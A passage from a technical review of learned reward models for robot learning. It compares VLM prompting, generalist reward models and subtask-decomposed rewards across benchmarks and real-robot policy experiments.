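The results with CLIP in 2023 encouraged researchers to expect that larger models would fix the remaining errors. In later work, whether a larger model scores tasks better has depended heavily on how the method obtains the score. For TOPReward, moving from the 8-billion to the 32-billion version of Qwen3-VL lowered the order correlation from 0.94 to 0.86 on the 113 tasks, but raised it from 0.87 to 0.89 on a set of public robot datasets. With Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell to 0.43 on the public datasets. Chen, Harrison and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the Gemini interface, which forces every prompt into a chat format that also worsened the open models' results.

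Memmel and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 28 models from four families. The models were biased towards success. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and described it as unfolding, the model wrote code that rewarded the amount of change between frames, so any movement counted as progress. Other prompts include instructions meant to prevent such shortcuts. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), one prompt has the model judge whether the later of two observations is closer to the goal, with a warning not to treat elapsed time alone as evidence.

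D&A ("describe and assess") separates the two jobs. In one call, the model lists the objects in the scene. In another, it describes what the robot does without being given the instruction, so that it has no expected outcome to confirm. In a third, it receives the description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that. In an ablation, this raised agreement with the true ranking of videos from 0.49 for a plain prompt to 0.63. The gain reported in the paper's text is larger, at 0.26, and doesn't match its table. Separating the jobs without listing the objects made the scores worse, because the description often left out the object that mattered.

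The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of video pairs that the scores rank correctly minus the share they rank incorrectly. With D&A, τ rose with model capability in all four families, and reached 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon on a benchmark of unfamiliar robot videos. If there are no ties, 0.73 means that about 87% of pairs are in the right order. GVL improved much more slowly with better models, and TOPReward got worse. On a second benchmark of 54 videos, built by Memmel and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.27 with GVL, 0.44 with a plain prompt and 0.67 with D&A. The choice of prompt made a very large difference, at least on these short videos.

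There is reasonable evidence that better vision-language models give better rewards, but it covers one way of prompting and comes from the group that invented that method. The evidence is less relevant to long tasks because both benchmark scores use only the reward at the final step, and a model can rank finished attempts correctly while giving misleading rewards along the way.

The robot experiments are more informative about learning. A pretrained policy meant to put fruit in a bowl kept picking up a toy ice cream cone, and succeeded 10% of the time. Online reinforcement learning with D&A's scores raised its success rate to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward it ended at 5%, because the cone and the banana both received high rewards. Chen, Harrison and colleagues had reported that TOPReward does respond to the instruction. The two findings may be compatible, because their test rescaled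 the scores to show which instruction fits each video best. A reward can be slightly higher for the right instruction and still be almost as high for the wrong object.

Memmel and colleagues also used recorded data to train a two-armed robot to move books. In one task, the robot had to nudge a book out, grasp it and place it on a table. A policy trained on the actions that D&A rated highest took 19 seconds on average, compared with 28.5 seconds for ordinary cloning. These are useful results on real robots, but the tasks last seconds and have at most a few subtasks.

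The limited number of frames is also a problem for longer videos. D&A typically uses eight frames and interpolates the rewards between them linearly. The frames are about 3.4 seconds apart in a 24-second video, but would be 3.4 minutes apart in the 24-minute light-bulb task. The robot could then drop the bulb and pick it up again between two frames while the reward kept rising. Using more frames would help, but Memmel and colleagues already list cost, delay and restricted context windows among the method's limitations, along with the difficulty of putting distances and positions into words.

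Even a complete record of a task may not be enough to score it correctly. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested progress reward models on cases in which the correct score depends on context. The models' estimates were far from the true progress even when they had the whole history, but their errors fell by 77% to 82% once they received the relevant context. Most of the error in those cases therefore came from missing or unused information about the task, and better vision would not necessarily have reduced it.

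## The view that one reward model should be trained on many robot tasks

A better prompt can improve a VLM's rewards, but it doesn't change what the model has learned about robots. Other researchers therefore train the VLM to score recordings of many robots and tasks, and then use it on new ones. Progress looks similar in many tasks. For example, a gripper closes on an object, and the object reaches the place given in the instruction. These researchers therefore argue that a model trained on enough variety should recognise progress in an unfamiliar task.

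One argument for training a single reward model on many robot tasks is that general-purpose models misjudge robot scenes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 VLMs score 2,831 robot episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters was off by 0.89 points on average. After training on scored robot episodes, the same model was off by 0.67, the best result of all 22. Training a model to reason about robots in general does not seem to be enough, since Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was trained for this and was off by 0.91.

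Varied data also seem to help with new tasks. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, with and without roughly 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of data from many robots. On successful videos of 17 other tasks, the rank correlation between the model's scores and time elapsed was 0.79 with the extra recordings and 0.64 without them.

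A specialised model can also be small enough to score every practice episode. Lee and colleagues run a slow labelling pipeline once, using several model calls, and then train models with 4 or 8 billion parameters to predict the score in a single pass.

Training labels are hard to find because most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, and scoring failed attempts frame by frame takes a lot of human work. Developers therefore derive labels from the recordings themselves, and each method assumes something about how tasks unfold.

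### Elapsed time as progress

The simplest label for a successful video is the share of it that has passed. Frame t of a video with T frames gets

p = t / T,

so the labels rise evenly to 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues use this label, and so do Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, who trained on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot.

The label is accurate only if work advances at a steady pace. Suppose one demonstrator opens the drawer in 5 seconds and needs 15 more to store the object and close the drawer. The view of the open, empty drawer gets the label 0.25. If another demonstrator needs 35 more seconds because the object is hard to grasp, the same view gets 0.125. A model that minimises squared error on both videos predicts about 0.19 for that view. The labels also keep rising when a demonstrator drops the object and has to pick it up again.

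Long tasks often combine subtasks of very different lengths. If positioning a ladder takes ten minutes and seating the light bulb takes one, positioning the ladder counts for ten times as much progress. The same subtask also counts for less in a longer task. Opening the first drawer counts for 0.25 when the robot has one object to store, but only about 0.04 when it has to repeat the routine six times. The model therefore has to determine the length of the entire task before it can score any part of it.

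The label also assumes that the recording stops when the task is complete. Operators often let the recording run while the robot returns to its resting position, so Liang and colleagues inspected ten recordings from each dataset and typically set the end of the task at 80–95% of the recording. They did not use the time labels for datasets where the end varied too much. A single percentage suits a dataset of similar tasks, but the last 5% of a recording is half a second in a ten-second clip and 72 seconds in the 24-minute light-bulb task, and the robot may still be working during that time.

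A model trained this way can also learn to count frames. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues gave their model the position of every frame, the rank correlation between its rewards and time rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on unseen successful videos. But the rank correlation between its rewards and how well an attempt went (failed, nearly successful or successful) fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They therefore mark the position of only the first frame.

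### Failures made from successes

A model that has seen only successes may give high scores to failures as well. Zhang, Luo and colleagues create artificial setbacks by playing a video forward to a random frame i and then backward for k frames. The labels rise to i/T and then fall again:

(i − 1)/T, (i − 2)/T, …, (i − k)/T.

With 16 frames, a turning point at frame 12 and four rewound frames, the progress labels rise to 0.75 and then fall to 0.50. If the robot had just picked up a cup, the rewound frames look like the robot dropping it. Without rewinding, the rank correlation for attempts of different quality fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Robometer also uses rewinding, and removing it harmed the ranking of real attempts more than removing any other type of training pair.

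Rewinding is accurate only if a setback looks like progress played backwards and undoes only the progress made. This is roughly true when a drawer slides shut too early, but not when a light bulb falls and breaks. The robot can no longer finish the task with that bulb, yet the label only returns to an earlier value.

In a long task, a late subtask may also be meant to reverse an early one. Rewinding a video of the drawer opening produces a video of it closing, with falling labels, but in the full task, closing the drawer is the last step and should raise the score. The model can distinguish the two cases only if one of its frames shows the object going into the drawer.

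Both groups also pair videos with the wrong instruction and set the progress label to zero throughout. Liang and colleagues take half of these pairs from within one dataset, so that the model cannot detect a mismatch just by recognising the laboratory. A label of zero is reasonable if the video shows no progress on the instructed task. But long tasks tend to share subtasks with other tasks. A video of a robot opening a drawer is labelled zero for "store the object in the drawer", although it shows the first of that task's three subtasks.

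Lee and colleagues instead pair successful videos with other instructions that the videos would satisfy only partly or not at all. A VLM describes each video in detail, language models propose the instructions, and a final check removes pairs whose score does not fit a written rubric. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot can be labelled as partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf, and as a failure to clean the pot. This avoids the automatic zero, but the training labels now depend on the judgement of general-purpose models, which the training is supposed to improve on. People checked only the test labels.

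The same group also cuts successful videos off early, keeps the instruction and scores the unfinished result. This assumes that an interrupted success resembles a real failure. In a clipped video of a ten-part task, the robot has done every earlier subtask correctly and in order, so these clips never show the model a robot that skipped the second subtask and carried on with the third. Five possible scores are also few for a ten-part task, because completing a subtask can raise the score at most four times.

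The evidence that these artificial failures help is mixed. Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model on successful Open X-Embodiment episodes and on RoboArena, a dataset of real policy attempts with human progress scores. Its average error on the benchmark was 1.45, which fell to 1.08 when they added rewritten instructions and to 0.85 when they also added clipped videos. But on the RoboArena part of the benchmark, where the failures are real, the error stayed at about 0.80 in all three cases. Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures provide variety that RoboArena, with its single type of robot, lacks. That is plausible, but the failures on which the model improved came from the same relabelling and clipping process as its training data.

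### Comparing whole attempts

Robotics labs have plenty of real failures, but it is hard to decide what score each frame should get. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model that takes videos of two attempts at the same instruction and outputs the probability q that the first is better. The loss is −log q if the first is better and −log(1 − q) if the second is. When one video shows a successful demonstration and the other a failed attempt, the correct answer is known without any frame labels.

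The model also estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame of the first video. Training adds up the three losses:

L = L(comparison) + L(progress) + L(success).

Because all three outputs come from one network, learning to compare attempts can improve the progress scores too. Liang and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment on unseen simulated household tasks. When they trained on progress alone, the final scores ranked attempts with a Kendall's τ of 0.63. Comparisons made only from successful demonstrations raised τ to 0.74 but lowered the order correlation on successful videos from 0.96 to 0.90, so anyone looking only at the order correlation would have rejected an improvement. Real comparisons with failed attempts raised τ to 0.92.

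Showing the model both videos together helps. On Liang and colleagues' real-world test, τ was 0.64 with this method but 0.33 when they scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

A label that ranks one attempt above another does not show which moment made it better. A failed grasp lasting a few seconds has few candidate moments. But if a robot completes nine parts of a ten-part task and fails the last, the label only ranks that attempt below a successful one, as it would an attempt in which the robot never moved. Training the reward model therefore runs into the same credit-assignment problem as sparse rewards. Human scores for partial success help, and Robometer uses them to choose the better of two attempts, but most of its datasets don't have them.

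Like D&A, Robometer uses only eight frames, which always include the first and the current one. By step 500, the frames are about 71 steps apart. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that using so few frames limits the model's memory of key events in very long tasks and in tasks where the camera cannot see everything.

### Ranking frames and predicting changes

Some models don't rely on the exact value of t/T. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) trains a VLM to score later frames of a video higher than earlier ones. Only the order of the frames matters, so an uneven pace does no harm, but a demonstration with a setback still produces wrong labels. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues' simulated test, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with time on unseen successful videos, and −0.18 with the quality of attempts. However, the model had only five demonstrations per training task in that test,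 while the method was designed for thousands of demonstrations and also uses failed ones.

Other models predict the change in progress between two images. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents VLAC, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. It was trained on general image-and-text data, robot and human recordings, and many constructed examples of stagnation, lost progress and irrelevant instructions. The network can also generate the robot's actions. On four real tasks, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice episodes, and up to 100% when people helped guide the practice.

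Robo-Dopamine, which Tan and colleagues adapt to each new task with one demonstration, also predicts changes. It estimates progress in discrete "hops" between states and combines them into a score. The model learned from 35 million samples of real robots, simulations and people.

A model that predicts changes can easily express a setback as a negative number, but it still has to estimate what fraction of the whole task a movement represents. When Liang and colleagues tested both models on unfamiliar robot videos, Robo-Dopamine reached a τ of 0.45 and VLAC stayed below 0.1. They left out the goal image that Robo-Dopamine normally receives, so its result is probably lower than it would be in its intended use.

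### Scoring unfamiliar tasks, robots and scenes

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 episodes and covers 14 types of robot. Lee and colleagues excluded its task descriptions from the training data but kept other episodes from the same datasets, so the benchmark tests generalisation to new tasks more than to new surroundings. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones, on a scale of 1 to 5. If all five correct scores were equally common, a model that always gave a 3 would have an error of 1.2.

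The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.67, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.69 and GPT-5 with 0.81. The smaller RoboReward model and Gemini 3 Pro both had 0.85, and the weakest model had 1.61. Robot-specific training clearly improved Qwen3-VL, but the larger trained model's error was only 0.02 lower than that of GPT-5 mini, which had no such training. These models date from 2025, and Memmel and colleagues' later results with D&A suggest that newer models and better prompts have strengthened the case for doing without robot-specific training.

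Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely across robots, scenes and camera views. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's spanned at least 0.37 to 1.49. Their own larger model was the most accurate overall, but its error was 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot in Tokyo, which is worse than always answering 3 would be if the true scores were evenly distributed. On another dataset it ranked eighth of the 22 models, with an error of 0.89 against 0.50 for the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a reward will work on a particular robot.

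Liang and colleagues tested performance in new surroundings more directly. They recorded successful, mediocre and failed attempts at tasks such as folding a towel, stirring a pot and unzipping a pencil case at three universities. None of the scenes were in the training data of any model compared, and some of the robots were absent from Robometer's. The number of recordings is 976 in the paper's text but 571 in its table. Robometer's τ was 0.64 in the table and 0.66 in the text. A τ of 0.64 means that it ranked about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50, GVL 0.19 and TOPReward 0.13.

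Both the data and the method seem to have contributed. Robometer's method reached 0.55 with RoboReward's smaller dataset. The GVL result came from GPT-5 mini, which nearly won on RoboRewardBench. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to that benchmark's coarse scores and its focus on the end of an episode. The prompt is another likely cause, given how much prompts changed the results of general models elsewhere.

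The best evidence that broad training transfers comes from an experiment on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections. Robometer had a τ of 0.44 without any training on RoboFAC, and 0.80 after fine-tuning on the dataset's 11,000 trajectories. The original Qwen3-VL reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning, so Robometer's earlier training on other robots was useful here and hard to replace with RoboFAC data alone.

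Without demonstrations from the target environment, ReWiND's correlation with time on unseen successful videos barely changed, but its correlation for ranking attempts dropped from 0.82 to 0.18. Part of the drop may be because ReWiND is a small network on top of fixed image and text encoders. When Liang and colleagues trained a larger version on Robometer's data, τ was 0.01. Transfer to new surroundings seems to need a pretrained VLM as well as varied recordings.

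### Policies trained with these rewards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained policies for eight of their unseen simulated tasks, such as closing a window and pulling a handle. They chose tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably. After 100,000 steps of online practice, success was 79%, averaged over the middle half of the results. Video-Language Critic reached about half that, and sparse rewards left success near zero. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Three of these tasks involved new clutter, a new object position or new instruction wording.

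A person indicated success on the real robot, so these rewards were only partly generated by the model. The researchers considered using a threshold on the progress score instead, but the range of scores varied too much between unseen tasks. Success also earned a large bonus, 200 in simulation. Those episodes lasted at most 128 steps and the score never exceeded 1, so the robot could not earn more by leaving the task unfinished than by completing it. In a 3,000-step episode with little discounting, it could earn more by leaving the task unfinished.

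Lee and colleagues used their larger model to give one score at the end of each episode. They trained a real robot arm on two unseen tasks, with these success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement of success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
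| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate reward model trained the better policy. In a separate simulation with three tasks, reward accuracy and final policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. Policies also trained faster with learned progress scores than with learned success judgements, and it made little difference whether the scores were continuous or had five levels.

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve π₀, a pretrained robot policy. Success at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes, compared with 55% using the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because its developers trained it to score complete episodes and the experiment also used it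 to decide when to end them.

Robometer also raised success in offline learning from a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations, to 2.4 times that of the best alternative. The policies learned best with a discount factor of 0.9, at which a reward 50 steps away keeps only 0.5% of its value. A reward that indicates progress at every step can apparently reduce the need to account for distant rewards, which would be very useful on long tasks if the scores remained accurate there.

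The policy experiments were much shorter than the tasks for which this would matter most:

| Reward model | Training data | Output | Longest episode in its robot experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Five demonstrations per training task, plus about 356,000 public recordings | Progress at each frame | 250 steps |
| RoboReward | 45,072 scored episodes | Score from 1 to 5 at the end | 70 steps |
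| Robometer | Over a million trajectories | Progress and success at each frame, and comparisons | 240 steps, or two stages of 200 |

ReWiND's 250 steps take about eight seconds at the robot's control rate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also report that their model gave a poor score to a successful demonstration in which two arms pick up a sponge, hand it over and scrub a plate. They suspect the causes were a lack of two-armed robots in the public data, a hidden sponge and a poor camera angle. The task also had several subtasks, so the example cannot separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliar images.

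Lee and colleagues describe their models as suited to short tasks. They leave longer tasks with several stages to future work because estimating progress and assigning credit become harder. Robometer's training data contain some long recordings, including about 34,000 from a two-armed mobile robot, but these are around 3% of the total.

In the longest policy experiment with Robometer, the robot put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. However, Robometer did not have to score the whole task, because a general-purpose VLM divided it into two instructions. The system moved on to the second when Robometer's estimated probability of success for the first exceeded 0.6.

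## The view that long tasks must be scored subtask by subtask

Some researchers think every long task must be divided into subtasks, as the one in Robometer's longest experiment was. Their reward models estimate which subtask the robot is on and how far it has got, then combine the two estimates into one reward.

Part of the case for this view is that a single description of the goal gives a nearly flat reward over much of a long task and can also favour the wrong behaviour. *VICtoR* (Hung, Lo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moving a block into a closed drawer, where earlier models would give high rewards for moving the block while the drawer was still shut.

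The other argument for this view is about labels. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that labelling progress by elapsed time was a severe problem in T-shirt folding. Flattening a crumpled shirt may take a few motions or many, so the same flattened shirt can get a progress label anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If a person marks the end of each subtask in every video, that moment can have the same score each time.

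### One description for each subtask

*RMTL* tests the language argument on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube. It uses the CLIP-based reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, but with three descriptions: an open gripper above the cube, a gripper pinching the cube, and a gripper lifting it. At each step, the reward is based only on the description of the current subtask and is averaged over six camera views. At first, a fixed rule chooses the subtask from the distance between the gripper and the cube. A small network trained to copy the rule then replaces it and improves by trial and error.

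In 1,000 test episodes from random starting positions, the robot succeeded about 98% of the time with the learned choice of subtask and never with a single description of the goal. The paper gives the success rate for the fixed rule as 94% in one part and 84% in another.

Switching descriptions can also give a robot an incentive to stall. A robot that has nearly finished approaching the cube might score −0.2 for the approach but −0.6 for the next subtask, so it could earn more by hovering at the boundary between them. *RMTL* keeps all rewards between −1 and 0 and adds a bonus of 1 for success. Hovering then brings a negative reward at every step, and finishing early ends these penalties.

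Separate descriptions may still not be enough. When the gripper starts far from the cube, its movements hardly change the similarity score, even for the description of the approach. *RMTL* therefore uses a reverse curriculum, which starts training close to the goal. The gripper begins just above the cube, and its range of starting positions widens over five levels as the success rate improves. The paper calls this curriculum necessary but reports no run without it. On a real ten-part task, a reverse curriculum would require someone to set up half-finished scenes by hand.

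The difference between 98% and 0% is strong evidence that one description can fail where several work, but episodes lasted at most 40 steps, so we can't infer much from it about long tasks. Both ways of choosing the subtask also relied on the simulator's exact positions, which a real robot doesn't have.

### Subtask, motion and progress

VICtoR divides subtasks further into motions. Opening a drawer, for example, consists of reaching for the handle and pulling. The reward takes four steps to compute:

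1. Before training, GPT-4 converts the instruction into a list of subtasks. Each entry contains the expected condition of every relevant object, such as "drawer closed", and the motions needed.
2. During an episode, an object detector finds the objects in the image and a classifier determines their condition. The current subtask is the one whose conditions all match.
3. A network based on CLIP compares the image with the descriptions of that subtask's motions and selects the closest.
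4. The same network estimates how far the selected motion has progressed.

These results form a potential,

Φ = λ(n + m) + p,

where n is the number of motions in completed subtasks, m the number already completed in the current subtask, and p the progress within the current motion. The constant λ is close to the largest possible p, so that Φ keeps rising from one motion to the next. If λ is 1 and the robot has opened the drawer (two motions) and is halfway through reaching for the block, Φ is 2.5. The policy receives the change in Φ at each step, plus a sparse reward for success.

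Hung and colleagues argue that training a reward model directly on long tasks harms the reward signal, because the parts of a long task vary in difficulty. Their explanation is brief, but a plausible mechanism is that the model has to fit motions of very different lengths onto one scale, so a short but decisive motion barely changes the score. To test their claim, they trained the same network on videos of complete tasks. Policies trained with its rewards matched VICtoR's on a task with one motion (99.9% success for both), but did slightly worse with two motions (94.2% against 98.8%) and much worse with four (36.8% against 58.9%).

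Training on single motions also means that new combinations of known motions need no new videos, but the method cannot score a motion that is absent from its training data.

PPO with a sparse reward never succeeded on tasks with three or more motions. On the five tasks with at least four motions, success averaged 63% with VICtoR and 20% with the best earlier reward model. On the longest task, which took six motions to open a drawer and then move a block, VICtoR's success rate was 31% and every alternative's was zero.

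In an ablation on a task with a box and a block, rewards for subtasks alone gave a success rate of 22.8%. Adding rewards for motions raised it to 29.7%, and adding rewards for progress within each motion raised it to 96.4%. Identifying the subtask was therefore far from sufficient, although Hung and colleagues did not test progress rewards without the subtask and motion rewards.

To save time, the researchers trained these policies with a ground-truth object detector, which a real robot would lack. The results therefore show what decomposition can achieve when the detector makes no mistakes. On real videos, the researchers compared only the reward curves.

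*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) presents REDS, which learns a reward from demonstrations already divided into subtasks. Predefined code divides the demonstrations for Meta-world, a simulated benchmark, and human annotators divide those for FurnitureBench, a furniture-assembly benchmark. Chen, Yu and colleagues criticise REDS for choosing the subtask by comparing images with text, which becomes unreliable when subtasks have similar descriptions, such as folding the near side and folding the far side of a T-shirt. They also object that its reward rises in steps, with little change in between.

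### Labels from subtask boundaries

SARM applies the boundaries directly to the progress labels. An annotator marks the first and last frame of each subtask in every demonstration. If subtask k lasts L(i,k) in demonstration i, and the whole demonstration lasts T(i), the average share of the subtask over M demonstrations is

a(k) = (1/M) Σ L(i,k) / T(i).

Let P(k−1) be the sum of the shares of all earlier subtasks. A frame that lies a fraction τ of the way through subtask k then gets the label

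y = P(k−1) + a(k) τ.

Take two demonstrations of storing an object in a drawer. In the fast one, opening the drawer takes 5 seconds, placing the object 12 and closing the drawer 3. In the slow one, the operator fails to grasp the object for 20 seconds, so placing takes 32 seconds and the other subtasks take as long as before. The shares are 25%, 60% and 15% in the fast demonstration and 12.5%, 80% and 7.5% in the slow one. Their averages are 18.75%, 70% and 11.25%, which gives these labels:

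| Moment | Elapsed time, fast | Elapsed time, slow | SARM, fast | SARM, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open, object on the table | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Object still on the table after 20 seconds of failed grasps | – | 0.625 | – | 0.625 |
| Object in the open drawer | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| Drawer closed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SARM's labels agree between the two demonstrations at subtask boundaries, which keeps a network from learning differences between the videos that have nothing to do with progress. A network trained on elapsed time can learn such differences because its labels conflict. It would average the conflicting labels only if it couldn't tell the two videos apart, and with few demonstrations it often can, for example by the lighting or the operator's style.

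Within a subtask, SARM still bases its labels on elapsed time. In this example, the object is where it was at the start of the subtask after 20 seconds of failed grasps, but the progress label has risen from 0.1875 to 0.625, the same value that elapsed time alone would give.

The model is small, with about 60 million parameters on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. Its inputs are the first frame of the episode, eight recent frames one second apart, and the robot's joint positions. One part of the network outputs a probability for each subtask, and SARM selects the most likely one. The other part receives the selected subtask and estimates τ, and the formula above then gives the progress score.

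Chen, Yu and colleagues trained SARM on 500 T-shirt demonstrations divided into five subtasks and 200 others divided into eight, with a tenth of each set held out. On the held-out videos, its mean squared error was 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND and 0.036 for REDS. They also tested it on 36 attempts by a real robot, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 of them correctly and ReWiND 27. REDS also got 27 right by the paper's counts, but its summary score in the paper corresponds to only 21. On the shorter task of unloading dishes, SARM's lead over ReWiND was smaller, with 30 correct against 28.

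In one failed attempt, the robot had almost folded the T-shirt when it crumpled it up and put it in the corner where folded shirts belong. ReWiND gave this final state a high score, whereas SARM's score reflected the failure. SARM also learns from rewound videos, and these seem essential for recognising setbacks. Without them, the error on demonstrations barely changed, but the number of correctly classified attempts fell from 35 to 30.

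### Folding T-shirts

Chen, Yu and colleagues used SARM to weight demonstrations for behaviour cloning. For each block of 25 actions, they calculate the change r in the progress score. The block gets a weight of 1 if r is above 0.01 and a weight of 0 if r is negative. In between, the weight is

w = (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of r. At 30 actions per second, a block lasts 0.83 seconds, so a demonstrator who gains 0.01 per block finishes in about 83 seconds. One who takes three minutes gains 0.0046 per block on average, and most of that demonstration counts only partly.

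They fine-tuned the pretrained policy π₀ on 200 hours of demonstrations of varying quality. After 40,000 training steps, the success rates were as follows:

| Training data and weights | Starting from a flattened shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes, equal weights | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| All demonstrations, weighted with ReWiND | 6/12 | 3/12 |
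| All demonstrations, weighted with SARM | 10/12 | 8/12 |

Selecting fast demonstrations helped with flattened shirts but not with crumpled ones, where the robot also has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to fold. Attempts could last up to five minutes, or 9,000 steps at 30 per second, which makes this task much longer than those used to train policies with ReWiND, RoboReward or Robometer. With only 12 trials per condition, the difference between 8 and 3 successes could be partly due to chance.

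This result, like others from weighted cloning, does not show that the reward can guide exploration. SARM had also learned from annotated examples of the same task. The paper's reinforcement learning experiment used a simulated task with two subtasks, reaching for a cube and lifting it.

### Action primitives shared between tasks

SARM needs a new list of subtasks, new annotations and a new model for each task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task-specific subtasks with 21 action primitives, such as picking, placing, inserting, sweeping and folding. The primitives were derived from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks and cover more than 90% of the recorded time. A further class covers everything else.

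One network identifies the current primitive from the last six seconds of video from three cameras. A second network estimates progress. Its final stage has ten small networks, called experts, and uses two of them for each estimate. The identified primitive determines which of eight selection rules picks those two, so progress in folding a cloth and progress in inserting a plate can be calculated differently.

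A primitive is less informative than a subtask in SARM's sense. "Folding" in a T-shirt task indicates roughly which stage the task has reached, but "picking" in a task with eight plates only identifies the type of movement, so the model must infer from the images how many plates remain. SARM2 also drops SARM's corrected labels. It predicts −(T − t)/T, the negative of the share of the recording that remains, which equals the elapsed-time label t/T minus 1. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found this easier to fine-tune on attempts of varying length. Recognising primitives may help the network estimate how far a task has advanced, but the labels still rise more slowly in a slower recording.

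On held-out demonstrations of ten tasks, the mean squared error was 0.020 for SARM2, 0.036 for ReWiND, 0.093 for Robometer and 0.107 for TOPReward. The SARM2 abstract claims an 80% reduction over the strongest baselines, but SARM2's error is 44% lower than ReWiND's. Without primitive recognition or separate selection rules, SARM2's error was 0.034. Restoring only primitive recognition lowered it to 0.026, which is fairly direct evidence that recognition helps.

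The more important experiment is about self-improvement, because the policy learns from its own attempts:

1. The researchers train a first policy by behaviour cloning and record about 100 of its attempts.
2. A person divides these recordings into segments and labels each as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. The reward model then trains on the labels.
3. Offline reinforcement learning on the demonstrations, with SARM2's rewards, produces a better starting policy.
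4. This policy makes 50 to 100 attempts per round. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains a small network that corrects the policy's actions. People only reset the scene and supervise the robot's safety.

Three sources of reward started from the same policy, with these results after three rounds:

| Source of the reward | Folding shorts, flat | Folding shorts, crumpled | Cleaning a whiteboard |
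|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further practice | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success only, recorded by a person | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

Robometer received the same labelled attempts, so extra labels alone do not explain SARM2's advantage. The two models differ in many other respects, so the advantage cannot be credited to the primitives alone either. Still, the tasks have time limits of two to four minutes, and the policy improved on behaviour it had produced itself, so the experiment is better evidence for decomposed rewards than weighted cloning is.

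The crumpled shorts remained difficult. Chen, Zheng and colleagues partly blame the reward, which is too imprecise to show whether the first attempts at flattening have made the cloth any flatter, so it is roughly constant or noisy during this stage. Dividing the task confined the uninformative reward to a single subtask but did not fix it.

### Advance and retreat within a subtask

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to decomposition mainly because they think coarse subtasks miss the changes within a subtask, especially when the robot makes a mistake and recovers. They also argue that rewound videos are too simple to represent such mistakes.

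ARM instead has annotators judge only whether the robot has advanced, retreated or made no real progress between two moments a short interval apart. The reward model learns to predict these three labels from a short history of images and joint positions, and separately predicts whether the task is complete. To obtain a progress curve, ARM sets the score at completion to 1 and works out the earlier scores by accumulating the predicted changes.

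Mao, Yu and colleagues tested ARM on folding a towel with two arms, a task with eight subtasks and a two-minute limit. They used 972 recordings, including 163 that show errors being corrected. The success rate was 62.1% with ordinary cloning, 78.5% when SARM weighted the data, and 99.4% with ARM. Combining ARM's labels with SARM's weighting method gave 92.3%, so about two-thirds of ARM's advantage over SARM came from the labels.

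The rest came from a different weighting rule. ARM multiplies each gain in progress by the recording's length divided by the average length. The average gain per second is 1/60 in a 60-second recording and 1/120 in a 120-second recording. If the average length is 90 seconds, the correction makes both 1/90. A recording that is long because it contains a useful recovery therefore no longer counts for less.

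These results support the objection, although they come from one task and from the group that developed ARM. The method also has a weakness, because its three labels record the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose the robot needs ten intervals to bring an object to the drawer and then drops it back onto the table within one. The true progress returns to zero, but the sum of the labels falls only from 10 to 9. After a second, successful attempt, the sum is 19, compared with 10 for a robot that never dropped the object.

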